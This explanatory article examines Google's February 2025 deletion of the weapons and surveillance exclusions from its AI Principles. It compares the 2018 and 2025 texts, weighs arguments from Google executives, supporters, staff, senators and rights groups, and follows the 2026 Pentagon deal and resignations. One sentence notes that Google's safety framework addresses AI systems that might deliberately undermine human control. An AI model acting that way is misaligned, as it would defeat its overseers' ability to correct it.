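# Google's February 2025 removal of the weapons and surveillance pledges from its AI Principles

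## What Google promised in 2018 and what it removed in February 2025

Google's AI Principles are the company's public statement of how it develops and sells artificial intelligence. Google first published them on 7 June 2018, with a section headed "AI applications we will not pursue" that had four entries, including weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the document with a shorter one that does not have this section. The same day James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, published a post about the update that did not mention the removal.

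The debate over the change is mostly about whether a company that sells general-purpose technology, such as a cloud service or a language model, should rule out some uses in advance or weigh each use's benefits against its risks. Google's 2018 document did both. Judging how much Google gave up in 2025 therefore requires a fairly close reading of the two texts to see what the exclusions covered that the weighing did not.

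### Project Maven and the staff protest

The exclusions came out of a dispute inside Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to end the company's involvement. By June more than 4,000 had signed, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*.

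Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that dozens of employees resigned in May, but other press reports from that summer counted at least twelve, so "dozens" may be too high. Google maintained throughout that its Maven work was not for use in weapons, but at the start of June it confirmed that it would not renew the contract. The Associated Press, in Daily Sabah's *Google rules out using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2018), reported that the new principles came only days after that decision. The timing strongly suggests that the exclusion list was a reply to the staff, though Pichai did not name Maven in the post that announced it.

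Google's 2018 post set out seven objectives for AI. It should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be made available only for uses that fit the other principles. Pichai called these "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development" and said they would affect business decisions. He also promised a "willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". Both critics and defenders of the 2025 removal can therefore cite the post in support of their position.

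### The four exclusions

After the objectives came the exclusion list. Google undertook not to "design or deploy AI" in these areas:

1. "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm." Where Google saw a "material risk of harm", it would go ahead only if it believed that "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks", and then with "appropriate safety constraints".
2. Weapons, and with them any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".
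3. Any technology that would "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms".
4. Any technology whose "purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The entry on overall harm is a benefit-risk test, even though it appears in a list of exclusions. It allows a project with a material risk of harm to proceed if Google thinks the benefits are much larger than the risks. The other three entries name kinds of technology that Google would refuse whatever the expected benefits.

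The scope of the weapons entry depends almost entirely on the phrase "principal purpose or implementation". A technology falls under the entry if its main purpose is to injure people or directly help injure them, or if that is the main thing it does once somebody has built it into a working system. A missile's guidance system clearly qualifies, but payroll software for an army clearly does not, because it helps the army fight only indirectly.

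Maven falls between those two. The purpose of software that labels vehicles in drone video is labelling. If an officer then uses the labels to choose what to strike, one can argue either that the software, as implemented, directly facilitates injury, or that it helps only indirectly because the officer's decision comes in between. The text contains no rule for settling this, and it is unclear whether the exclusion list would have forbidden Maven, the contract that led to it.

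General-purpose technology makes the problem worse. A language model has no single purpose, so injury is never its principal one, and whether the exclusion applies depends on whether Google assesses the model itself or the particular system that a customer builds with it. Google had seen some of this coming. Under the seventh objective it listed four factors for evaluating likely uses:

- the primary purpose and likely use of a technology, including how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful one
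- whether the technology is unique or generally available
- whether its use will have significant impact
- whether Google is providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer, or developing something custom

So in 2018 Google already distinguished between selling an army a general-purpose tool and building one specifically for it.

The surveillance pledge was narrower than many later summaries suggest. Google promised to stay out only of surveillance that breaks "internationally accepted norms", and it did not identify those norms. States disagree about how far they may watch people, and most regard their own practice as acceptable, so much of the pledge's meaning depends on whose norms count. Kelleher's headline called the pledge vague on the day it appeared. Human Rights Watch (2025) described a stronger promise than the one Google made when it wrote that the company had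 ruled out AI whose primary purpose is surveillance.

Google never excluded military customers. Pichai wrote directly below the list that "while we are not developing AI for use in weapons", the company would continue working with governments and the military "in many other areas". He named cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. "For use in weapons" is arguably broader than the list's wording, since it would cover a component whose own principal purpose is harmless. But the phrase was in Pichai's post, outside the list, and Google left it out of later copies of the principles.

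A 2024 copy of Google's *AI Principles* has the same four exclusions in the same words, but adds a sentence: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve." Pichai's 2018 post has only the general remark about adapting. Anyone who relied on the list in 2024 therefore had some notice that Google might change it, but not much. A reader would more naturally expect an evolving list to gain or lose an entry than to be removed entirely, and the introduction to the same 2024 copy describes setting "specific application areas we will not pursue" as part of the document's purpose.

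### The two texts compared

The 2025 text of Google's *AI Principles* replaces the seven objectives and four exclusions with three headings: "Bold innovation", "Responsible development and deployment", and "Collaborative progress, together". Much of the old content remains under these headings in shorter form.

| Subject | 2018 text | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Proceed where "overall likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides" | Develop and deploy where "likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
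| Weapons | No weapons, and no technology with injury as its "principal purpose or implementation" | Nothing |
| Surveillance | No surveillance technology "violating internationally accepted norms" | Nothing |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes their widely accepted principles | Oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms "to align with" those principles |
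| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| Unfair bias | A separate objective, with a list of sensitive characteristics | A clause about avoiding it |
| Testing | Tests in constrained environments and later monitoring, "in appropriate cases" | "Rigorous design, testing, monitoring, and safeguards" |
| Privacy | Notice, consent, and control over the use of data | "Promoting privacy and security" |
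| Intellectual property | Nothing | Respect for intellectual property rights |
| Judging likely uses | Four factors | Nothing |

Google kept the benefit-risk test almost word for word. It dropped "and downsides", as well as "we believe", which had marked the judgement as the company's own. The larger change was to the test's position. In 2018 it appeared under "Be socially beneficial" and again in the exclusion on overall harm. In 2025 it is the first bullet under "Bold innovation". Because the test survives, deleting the overall-harm exclusion made little difference, and the substantive loss was in the other three exclusions.

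The 2018 text in effect required a project to pass two tests. Its benefits had to be well above its risks, and it had to stay outside the excluded categories. Suppose Google had considered a targeting system for an allied army and concluded that it would save far more lives than it took. The 2018 text would still have ruled the system out, because weapons were an excluded category. The 2025 text keeps only the first test. Google may still turn down any weapons project whose benefits it doubts, but it no longer has a published reason to refuse one whose benefits it rates highly. In practice, the two versions differ only on weapons and surveillance projects that pass the first test, and how many do depends on how Google weighs benefits against risks.

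Both the 2018 and 2025 texts contain the phrase "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but they use it differently. In 2018, Google pledged not to build technologies whose purpose contravened those principles. In 2025, it listed them alongside "user goals" and "social responsibility" as things its oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms should "align with". The new text does not rank the three, so it is unclear which should give way if a customer's goals conflict with human rights law. Human Rights Watch objected to this wording within two days, as did the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025).

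The old entry also had a weakness. It applied to a technology's purpose, and hardly anyone builds a product in order to violate human rights. The new version's duty of diligence, from design through deployment, could in principle catch harms that a ban on bad purposes would miss. Whether it does depends on how Google's reviewers apply it, and the text doesn't specify when they must stop a project.

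Manyika and Hassabis were somewhat firmer in their post, *Responsible AI*, than Google was in the principles. They wrote that the company would focus on work that would "stay consistent with" the same principles of law and rights. They also kept part of the 2018 guidance on judging uses. Google would consider whether a job needs "bespoke research and development" or relies on "general purpose, widely-available technology", which corresponds to two of the four original factors. They left out the factor about primary purpose, the one most likely to pick out a weapon. For outright prohibitions, they referred readers to Google's product policies and terms of use, and their only example was illegal use of its services.

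The new wording has stayed in place. ConductAtlas, a site that records changes to companies' policies, recorded the opening passage with an access date of 8 October 2026.

### How the deletion came to light

The old list was still on Google's principles page in a copy archived on 15 January 2025. Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in the Washington Post report *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, found that it was still there on Thursday 30 January. The new text replaced it on Tuesday 4 February.

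Google announced that day that it was updating the principles, but the announcement was hard to find and did not say what had been removed. It appeared in a post titled *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work*. Manyika and Hassabis began with an annual progress report, followed by a new version of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's protocol for handling dangerous capabilities in its most powerful models. They then turned to the principles. Their reasons for the update included AI's spread as a general-purpose technology and a global competition in which they said democracies should lead. They ended the discussion with a summary of the three new headings.

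The same post lists what the new version of the Frontier Safety Framework included: recommendations on security against theft of the models, a procedure for preventing misuse, and an approach to AI systems that might deliberately undermine human control. For the principles, the post lists only what the new document contained, and the words "weapons" and "surveillance" appear nowhere in the post. Hassabis, who co-wrote the post, is unlikely to have thought the subject minor, since he had said in 2015 that the terms of Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind kept the laboratory's technology out of military and surveillance uses.

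*Talk Is Easy* (Pillai, 2025) reported that Google had also added a line above Pichai's 2018 post telling readers that it had updated the principles. The Daily Beast's *Google Quietly Lifts Ban on AI Use for Surveillance and Weapons* described the line as a note sending readers to the new version. Google left the 2018 post online, so anyone who opened both pages could work out what had changed. The Daily Beast and Futurism both wrote that Google had acted "quietly", which seems about right.

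Bloomberg reporters Love, Solon and Alba (2025) compared the new page with screenshots of the old one in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. When they asked Google for comment, a spokesperson sent them the Manyika and Hassabis post. The news agency AFP got the same answer, according to its story in Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

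It is less clear which newsroom noticed the removal first. Engadget's *Google now thinks it's OK to use AI for weapons and surveillance* credits The Washington Post, while Futurism and the technology site TechCrunch credit Bloomberg. The blogger Werdmuller (2025) quoted TechCrunch's credit in *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website*, which is timestamped 00:16 Universal Time on 5 February, early evening on the 4th in New York. Bloomberg's report must have been out before then. The syndicated copy of the Post's report gives only a date, 5 February. Bloomberg's claim is therefore better documented, but the Post was not necessarily later, and the two may well have found the deletion independently. None of these outlets credits Google with pointing it out.

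The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, systematically looks for edits of this kind and runs a public log called Watchtower. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the log tracks both changes to companies' AI safety policies and violations of them. Gallagher's example of a company rewriting a promise rather than breaking it is Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped a commitment to pause development when it could not meet its safety thresholds.

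The cases that Gallagher discusses concern safety frameworks, in which companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and say what they will do when a model crosses them. The large US developers promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would follow their frameworks, and laws in California and New York now require frontier AI companies to publish a framework and follow it. Google's is called the Frontier Safety Framework. The AI Principles are a separate document, which Google wrote in 2018 and rewrote in 2025, both times on its own initiative.

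## The case for the change, from Google and its supporters

Google has not published a direct argument for deleting the exclusion list. The nearest thing is Manyika and Hassabis's February 2025 post. Put in order, Google's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. AI has become a general-purpose technology. Billions of people use it, countless organisations build on it, and it is becoming as pervasive as mobile phones.
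2. Shared standards now exist. The G7 group of leading democracies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and individual countries have published frameworks for safe AI. Google bases its annual report on one from NIST, the US standards agency.
3. There is a global competition for leadership in AI, in an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape".
4. Democracies should lead, guided by values such as "freedom, equality, and respect for human rights".
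5. Companies and governments that share those values should work together on AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security".

Only the points about general-purpose technology and shared standards bear directly on whether a company should have fixed exclusions. The rest are reasons to work with democratic governments, including their armed forces, which Google was already free to do. Global competition is a reason to remove the weapons pledge only if democracies need weapons, or help with weapons, from Google in particular. Many people believe they do, but Manyika and Hassabis did not write that. Removing the surveillance pledge is even harder to justify on these grounds. It ruled out only surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and wanting AI to be guided by human rights is, if anything, a reason to keep it.

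The point about general-purpose technology is the best of the five. A rule about purpose is hard to apply to a model that hospitals, banks and armies all buy. But for the same reason, the old weapons pledge would rarely have stopped Google from selling such a model, so keeping it would have restricted Google little. Google could have replied that an ambiguous promise causes problems of its own, because staff and managers will read it differently and reopen the argument with every contract. That seems a fair worry after Project Maven, though the post does not raise it.

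Shared standards are a weaker reason for the change. NIST's framework is voluntary guidance on how an organisation can identify, measure and manage risks, and it leaves the organisation to decide how much risk to accept. It could plausibly replace Google's 2018 objectives on safety and testing, but it has no list of forbidden uses that could replace the weapons pledge. *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work*, a commentary from the AI researcher Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, is sympathetic to Google's change but notes that no widely accepted global framework governs AI in combat.

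### The safeguards that remain

The safeguards in the post were the benefit-risk test, international law and human rights, Google's product terms, and whether a job needs custom development. The product terms are a real limit on ordinary customers but probably a weak one on governments. They ban illegal use, but a government makes the law and has its own lawyers to interpret it. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) also lists child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information among the areas its usage policies cover, but these have little to do with how an army chooses targets.

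The question about bespoke work combines two of the four factors in the 2018 text into a single choice and omits a case the old text named, integrating tools for a customer. The omission matters for defence work, where a supplier may adapt a standard model to run on the customer's own network. It is unclear whether such a job would count as bespoke.

It is also unclear how the answer should affect Google's responsibility. The natural reading is that Google bears more responsibility for something it builds to order than for something anyone can buy, but Hassabis has since used this distinction slightly differently.

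### "Nothing's changed about our principles"

Ten days after the update, Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) carried an interview with Hassabis from a summit in Paris. "Our values and our intent has not changed," he said. He said circumstances had changed, because many companies now offered large language models, making much of the technology "commoditized", and because Western democratic values were under threat. He thought Google had a duty to help where it was uniquely capable, for instance with defences against AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though he added that some countries were building them.

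Hassabis went further in an interview that TIME published on 27 April 2025. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) reminded him of the 2014 promise to keep DeepMind's technology out of military hands and asked whether he had compromised. Hassabis said he had not. He said the world had become "a much more dangerous place" and nobody could assume any longer that democratic values would win. He also said, "Nothing's changed about our principles." According to him, the fundamental principle had always been to weigh benefits against harm and demand that the benefits be substantially greater, and respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there".

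Alex Turner, a research scientist, left Google DeepMind over Google's April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he argues that "I'll decide when I see it" is not a principle, because nobody can violate it. He says a principle is a commitment people make in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later. He adds that Hassabis cannot have both removed the prohibitions and left the principles unchanged.

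Hassabis is right that both versions include the benefit-risk test and the phrase about international law and human rights, although the phrase no longer defines something Google would refuse to do. But he is wrong that weighing benefits against risks was always fundamental. In its 2018 list of exclusions, Google allowed for weighing only in the entry on overall harm and left it out of the entry on weapons.

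On a more charitable reading, the exclusions only reflected how Google weighed the tradeoffs in 2018. Weapons work did not seem worthwhile then, but the world has become more dangerous, and the same values now lead to a different conclusion. This reading is coherent, and it fits Hassabis's comments to Axios about values and intent better than his comments to Perrigo about principles. But Google gave the public a list of things it would not do, and people reasonably took that as a promise.

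Turner's reply goes too far in one respect, because "substantially outweigh" is a standard. Google would violate it by approving a project whose benefits its own reviewers thought only slightly outweighed the harms. Case-by-case review can also end in refusal. Turner cites Bloomberg's report that Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone-swarm technology in February 2026 after an internal ethics review, though the company officially blamed a lack of resources. The main loss is outsiders' ability to check whether Google follows its principles. Anyone who learned in 2019 that Google was building a targeting system could have said that it had broken its pledge, but today they would also need to see Google's own estimate of the benefits and harms.

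Turner's other objection seems stronger. Google cannot weigh a use without knowing what it is, and it cannot know this if a contract lets the government do anything lawful with a model. Google could still weigh the contract as a whole by guessing the likely mix of uses, but that would be much less specific than the evaluation Manyika and Hassabis had promised when they said Google would be "always evaluating specific work".

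A partly separate argument is that other models are available anyway. Hassabis told Perrigo that once a model is open source, "the whole world can use it for anything", so a refusal by Google prevents very little. This is persuasive for technology an army could download for free, but less so for Google's best models. Hassabis also said that open models were perhaps not quite as good, and a ministry that pays for Gemini presumably thinks the difference matters. For bespoke work, he named cyber defence and biosecurity. The 2018 list did not forbid defensive work in either field, so his examples do not explain why Google had to remove it.

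### Whether lines drawn in advance can hold

Hassabis made a better argument against fixed exclusions when discussing a different subject, DeepMind's failed attempt to win a semi-independent structure inside Google. In a passage from Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* that Turner quotes, he recalls considering a safety charter and deciding that bright-line principles were unrealistic, because "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places" if you draw them years ahead. He also thought an independent board would probably fail in a crisis. He concluded that it was better to earn the trust of Google's leaders and be present when a decision came up.

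The 2018 exclusions are decent evidence for his view. Google wrote them in response to Maven, yet it is still unclear whether they covered Maven. A flat ban on weapons may also prohibit systems that few people object to, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles. Even Turner's proposed standards for military contracts allow for such defences.

A poorly chosen limit can be revised, and Google's 2024 copy of the principles said that the list might evolve. Turner's draft attempts such a revision, with a narrower rule that a human must control each use of force. Hassabis could answer that any new limit would become as outdated as the old one. His own record suggests that at least one would not. He signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons in 2018 and told Axios in 2025 that he still opposed them. He has kept that position through seven years of very fast technical change, and Google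 could have written it into the new text.

The alternative he prefers depends on who is involved in the decisions. He told Axios that he was comfortable because Google had "the right committees" and the right people in senior positions. Turner objects that a person involved in the decisions faces the same pressure as a board would, with less transparency and with shares and friendships at stake. This suggests that trust in particular people is no more reliable than fixed rules and gives outsiders less information to judge by. It doesn't show that fixed rules work better, since Google's leaders were able to delete theirs.

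### How Google defended its position in 2026

Laurie Richardson, Google's vice-president for trust and safety, wrote in the foreword to the February 2026 progress report that the AI Principles continued to guide the company's work and that Google had updated them to reflect its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks" of the technology. The foreword doesn't mention geopolitical competition or national security, which had been prominent in the post a year earlier. Google also describes expert reviews before it launches a model or product. Those reviews are useful, but whether to let an army use Gemini is a separate decision from whether to launch it.

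The April agreement, which lets the Pentagon use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", needed a more direct defence. A Google spokesperson gave one in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), saying the company was proud to be part of a broad group of AI suppliers supporting national security. The spokesperson said its work included logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. The 2018 text would have allowed all of these. They are good reasons to have the Pentagon as a customer, but the agreement covers much more than these examples.

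The spokesperson also called it responsible to provide "API access to our commercial models" on industry-standard terms. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model. According to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), Google said that it had amended an existing Pentagon contract and that the deal included such access. This defence draws on the old distinction between general tools and custom work, since Google supplies a standard product and the customer decides what to do with it. In 2018 Google used the distinction to help judge projects, but the weapons pledge applied regardless.

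The spokesperson also said Google remained committed to a "consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weaponry, "without appropriate human oversight". So Google is still willing to name uses it considers wrong, but it does so in a press statement rather than in the AI Principles, and in narrower terms than in 2018. Repeating these two limits seems inconsistent with the argument that drawing lines in advance is a mistake.

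Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, sent staff a memo on 28 April, after more than 600 of them had signed a letter against the company's Pentagon AI deal. He wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defense departments" since its early years, but did not directly confirm that the contract existed, according to Miller (2026), in *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*. He also said this work would continue, according to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Like Hassabis, Walker stressed continuity. Google did have military customers before 2025, but an account of steady support for defence leaves out the period when it gave up Maven and promised not to build weapons.

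Nolan adds that Google could point to OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which had accepted similar terms, and to the legal and business risks of refusing. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it insisted on limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. This partly explains why a company would sign in April 2026, but it does much less to explain why Google removed its exclusions fourteen months earlier, before the Anthropic dispute.

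### Supporters outside Google

Andrew Ng, who founded Google Brain and later left the company, welcomed the change within days. "I'm very glad that Google has changed its stance," he told a conference of military veterans in San Francisco, according to Kowatek's *Andrew Ng is ‘very glad’ Google dropped its AI weapons pledge*, a repost of TechCrunch's report. He said the Maven protests had baffled him because soldiers were willing to shed blood for the country, and he did not see how an American company could refuse to help them. He also argued that the key to American AI safety was to keep up with China technologically, and he expected AI drones to "completely revolutionize the battlefield".

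Ng supplies a premise that Manyika and Hassabis left out. If drones will decide wars and China is building them, an American company that keeps its best engineers away from weapons leaves its own country's soldiers worse off. This is a real argument against the weapons entry, and the 2018 offer of help with recruitment and veterans' healthcare does not answer it. Its strength depends on how hard Google's help is to replace. *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work* reports that contractors such as Anduril, Palantir and Northrop Grumman moved in while Google stayed away. Ng's argument is stronger if they did the job worse than Google would have, but if they did it well, soldiers lost little by Google's absence.

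According to the same commentary, democracies have a right to defend themselves, and "refusing to engage with [military AI] doesn't make the risks go away". That is true, but a company can engage with military AI and still decline to build some of it. Neither Ng nor the commentary gives a reason for dropping the surveillance pledge.

Another argument is that private companies should not have the final say over how the military uses their software. Pentagon officials refuse to give them that power, the Washington Examiner reported, although the officials say they do not want mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. There is a serious democratic case for this position, because voters can remove a government and legislators can investigate one, while almost nobody can remove the head of Google. If a supplier could switch off a weapon during a war because its executives disliked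 the war, unelected people would have power over how the war was fought.

However, the Pentagon's argument is mainly about who controls the technology after a sale. The exclusion list concerned what Google would choose to build and sell, and when a company declines a contract, the government can still write its own policy and find another supplier. The argument is therefore a better reason to deny suppliers a veto in their contracts than to remove exclusions from a company's principles. It also depends on the law already setting suitable limits on military AI. Where legislators have not yet set limits, uses they failed to consider count as lawful, and a decision left to elected governments is in practice made by the department buying the software.

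## The case against the change, from employees, rights groups and politicians

Critics of the change were more concerned with the purpose of a published promise, and whether Google should have dropped one without saying so, than with defence and competition with China, the main subjects of supporters' arguments.

### A promise withdrawn without explanation

Google had adopted the exclusion list after its staff protested, and some of them felt it should not have removed the list without asking them. Parul Koul, a software engineer and president of the Alphabet Workers Union, objected in the union's *Statement from AWU-CWA Regarding Google Abandoning Its AI Ethics* (2025) that Google had acted "without input from its employees or the broader public". She said staff had long felt that the company "should not be in the business of war". According to a Business Insider report that the radio station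 Kastle FM reposted, other employees shared memes about the change on Memegen, Google's internal message board. One showed Pichai searching for "how to become weapons contractor?", and another quoted "Are we the baddies?", a line from a comedy sketch about Nazi soldiers. These memes show that some employees were dismayed, but a few memes are not enough to tell how many felt that way.

Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Love and colleagues that the removal erased the work of many people in AI ethics and activism. She also predicted that Google would "probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people". The new text permits such work, but whether her prediction comes true depends on which contracts Google accepts.

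Three Democratic senators, Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch, complained to Pichai in a letter of 19 February 2025 that Google's post "made no reference to the removal of these long-standing commitments" (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). The closest they found was a line about pursuing AI responsibly "throughout the development and deployment lifecycle". They asked Google to answer seven questions by 7 March, beginning with why it had removed the limits on weapons and surveillance.

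The senators were right that Google did not mention the removal in its post. Google thereby avoided defending the decision, and critics had to guess at its reasons. But this is a complaint about candour, and it would apply even if removing the list had been the right decision.

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, also criticized the change. *Why I left Google DeepMind* quotes an April 2025 interview in which he said he was very disappointed, particularly because he knew that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin disliked military uses of AI. Hinton said he had no inside information but "could speculate" that Google feared ill-treatment by the Trump administration if it would not make weapons. Fortune pointed out that Google posted the new text weeks after Pichai attended Trump's inauguration. That timing is consistent with Hinton's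 speculation, but also with other explanations.

### Commitments that outsiders cannot test

Rights groups also objected to the wording that replaced the list. In *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons*, Human Rights Watch criticised Google for promising to "align with" human rights without explaining how. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". The US privacy group EPIC complained of "imprecise commitments" in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025). However, the words EPIC quoted, about AI that "supports national security", come from Manyika and Hassabis's post, not the principles.

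The senators' questions illustrate the practical difference between the old pledges and the new text. In three of their seven questions, the senators reused the old categories and asked whether Google was developing anything that could be considered a weapon, anything for surveillance that violates accepted norms, or anything likely to cause overall harm. Google could answer each with a yes or a no, and at least on weapons an investigator could later show that the answer was false. The senators could only ask for "a detailed description" of how Google planned to uphold the new text.

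Human Rights Watch said it was unclear how far Google had followed its earlier principles, but that staff could at least cite them when objecting to a project. Turner credits the principles for Google's 2018 decision to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract.

Critics can still cite the 2025 principles, which commit Google to "appropriate" human oversight. In October 2026, current and former staff told the BBC that they were worried about the level of human oversight at critical moments in military use, according to 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese-language summary of the BBC's report. A Google spokesperson replied that the company follows a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts, which includes compliance with the AI Principles. The principles cannot settle this disagreement because they don't specify what oversight would be appropriate for an army.

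Humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid undue collateral damage. In its statement, the NYU centre doubted that current AI models could meet either requirement and asked Google to detail the safeguards it would use to comply. A promise to test every military system against those two rules would have been narrower than a ban on weapons, but much easier to check than a promise to "align with" human rights.

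### The limits of voluntary promises

Human Rights Watch also argued that voluntary guidelines are no substitute for "regulation and enforceable law", because an industry leader can suddenly abandon its own prohibitions. It expected a "race to the bottom". In Amnesty International's *Google’s shameful decision to reverse its ban on AI for weapons* (2025), the researcher Matt Mahmoudi called the decision a "dangerous precedent". EPIC noted that Google removed this private safeguard shortly after Trump overturned a public one, his predecessor's executive order on safe AI.

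This position has some tension in it, because if voluntary principles don't bind anyone, Google gave up little by deleting some of its own. The best reply is probably that a weak safeguard matters more where no stronger one exists, and the law has large gaps. The EU's AI Act bans most live facial recognition in public places and strictly regulates other surveillance, but it excludes military applications, as the NYU centre pointed out. Legal experts told Nolan that the US government may lawfully buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance of Americans. It is unclear whether Google's old surveillance pledge would have covered this, since Google never identified the norms the pledge referred to. But the pledge at least gave staff and outsiders grounds to object to a lawful use.

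Legislation would also address Hassabis's point that other models are available if Google refuses, because a law, unlike one company's promise, would apply to Google's competitors too.

### DeepMind's own promises

Google DeepMind had made two promises of its own before 2025. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner quotes Hassabis as saying that, under the terms of Google's 2014 purchase of the laboratory, armed forces and intelligence agencies would get "no technology coming out of DeepMind". In 2018 DeepMind signed a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. Hassabis signed it personally, as did his co-founder Shane Legg and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist.

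The 2014 condition was much broader than Google's exclusion list, because it also ruled out the military cybersecurity and training work that Pichai said Google would continue. The condition no longer seems to apply in practice. Perrigo said in his interview with Hassabis that militaries, including those of the United States and Israel, now bought DeepMind's technology, and Hassabis did not dispute this.

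The 2018 pledge is narrower, and the signatories have not disowned it. Hassabis still says he opposes lethal autonomous weapons, and Dean publicly reaffirmed his own commitment in 2026. Turner argues that the 2025 update and the April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon both appear to violate the pledge. He seems to be wrong about the update, since deleting a promise not to build weapons is not the same as building them or helping others build them. The agreement is a harder case. Turner argues that Google is supplying its best AI to a military that wants autonomous weapons, and has signed away its ability to restrict how the military uses it. He says this counts as support, and that not knowing the details is no excuse.

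A signatory could reply that supplying a general-purpose model does not mean supporting everything a customer might do with it. An anonymous DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that current models such as Gemini are too slow and too large to run on something like a drone. The researcher was more worried about the precedent for later, more capable systems. There is no public evidence that Google has helped to build a lethal autonomous weapon, but if it had done so on a classified network, the public might not know.

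Turner says a signatory now has three honest options: explain how staying at Google is consistent with the pledge, say they no longer hold it, or leave. This seems reasonable. Hassabis has repeatedly opposed these weapons, but that only partly answers Turner, since it doesn't explain how he reconciles the pledge with the agreement.

### Staff opposition in 2026

Much of the public information about the opposition inside DeepMind comes from Turner, one of its organisers, who warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations. He began in January by objecting to Google's sales to US immigration agencies. In late February, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, he organised a petition asking Dean to do all he could to prevent any agreement that crossed "these basic red lines". About 250 people at DeepMind and Google's research division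 signed it.

The New York Times reported that many of the petition's signatories opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world, but left that demand out to improve their chances. Turner now regrets the omission. In March, Dean and other Google researchers signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The newspaper's sources said the signatures added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google.

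Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for Google's military contracts, which would have allowed a good deal of military work. Its main provisions were:

- A human must have appropriate control over each use of force by a system that selects and attacks targets.
- Nobody may use Google's AI to turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals who are not already subjects of an investigation.
- Where a government demands "all lawful use", Google must see the legal memoranda that justify the intended uses, and may decline those that fall short of its standards.
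- A seven-member body of senior staff advises on contracts. The cloud division gets two seats, and reviews can delay a deal by at most ten days.
- If executives override the body's advice, a yearly report tells all AI employees.

Turner says specialists in military and surveillance law praised the proposal. He sent it to Hassabis on 1 April, and Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner says they passed him to junior colleagues and never gave an assessment. He accepts that the Pentagon would have refused these terms, but argues that Google could then have turned down the contract. The proposal suggests that Google had options between a flat ban on weapons and a contract for anything lawful.

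A larger group wrote to Pichai in April, just before news of the agreement broke. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their warning that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". According to Quartz (2026), more than 18 senior staff signed, including some vice-presidents, and the signatories also wanted full disclosure of existing defence contracts and a standing ethics board with employee members. Nolan counted close to 600 signatures and Turner more than 600. An anonymous researcher later put the figure at around a thousand.

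The letter went further than the 2018 exclusion list, which had not ruled out work just because it was classified. Turner thought this was the wrong place to set the limit, but he signed because he considered it better than having no limit.

Several people resigned after Google signed. Turner left on 9 June. Stenlund (2026), in *Google-chef lämnar i protest*, reports that René Mayrhofer, who worked on Android security, told colleagues the same month that he desperately hoped Google's leaders would rediscover their moral compass. TechSpot's *Android engineer leaves Google amid concerns over defense partnerships* describes him as a principal software engineer, while Collins (2026), in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*, calls him a director.

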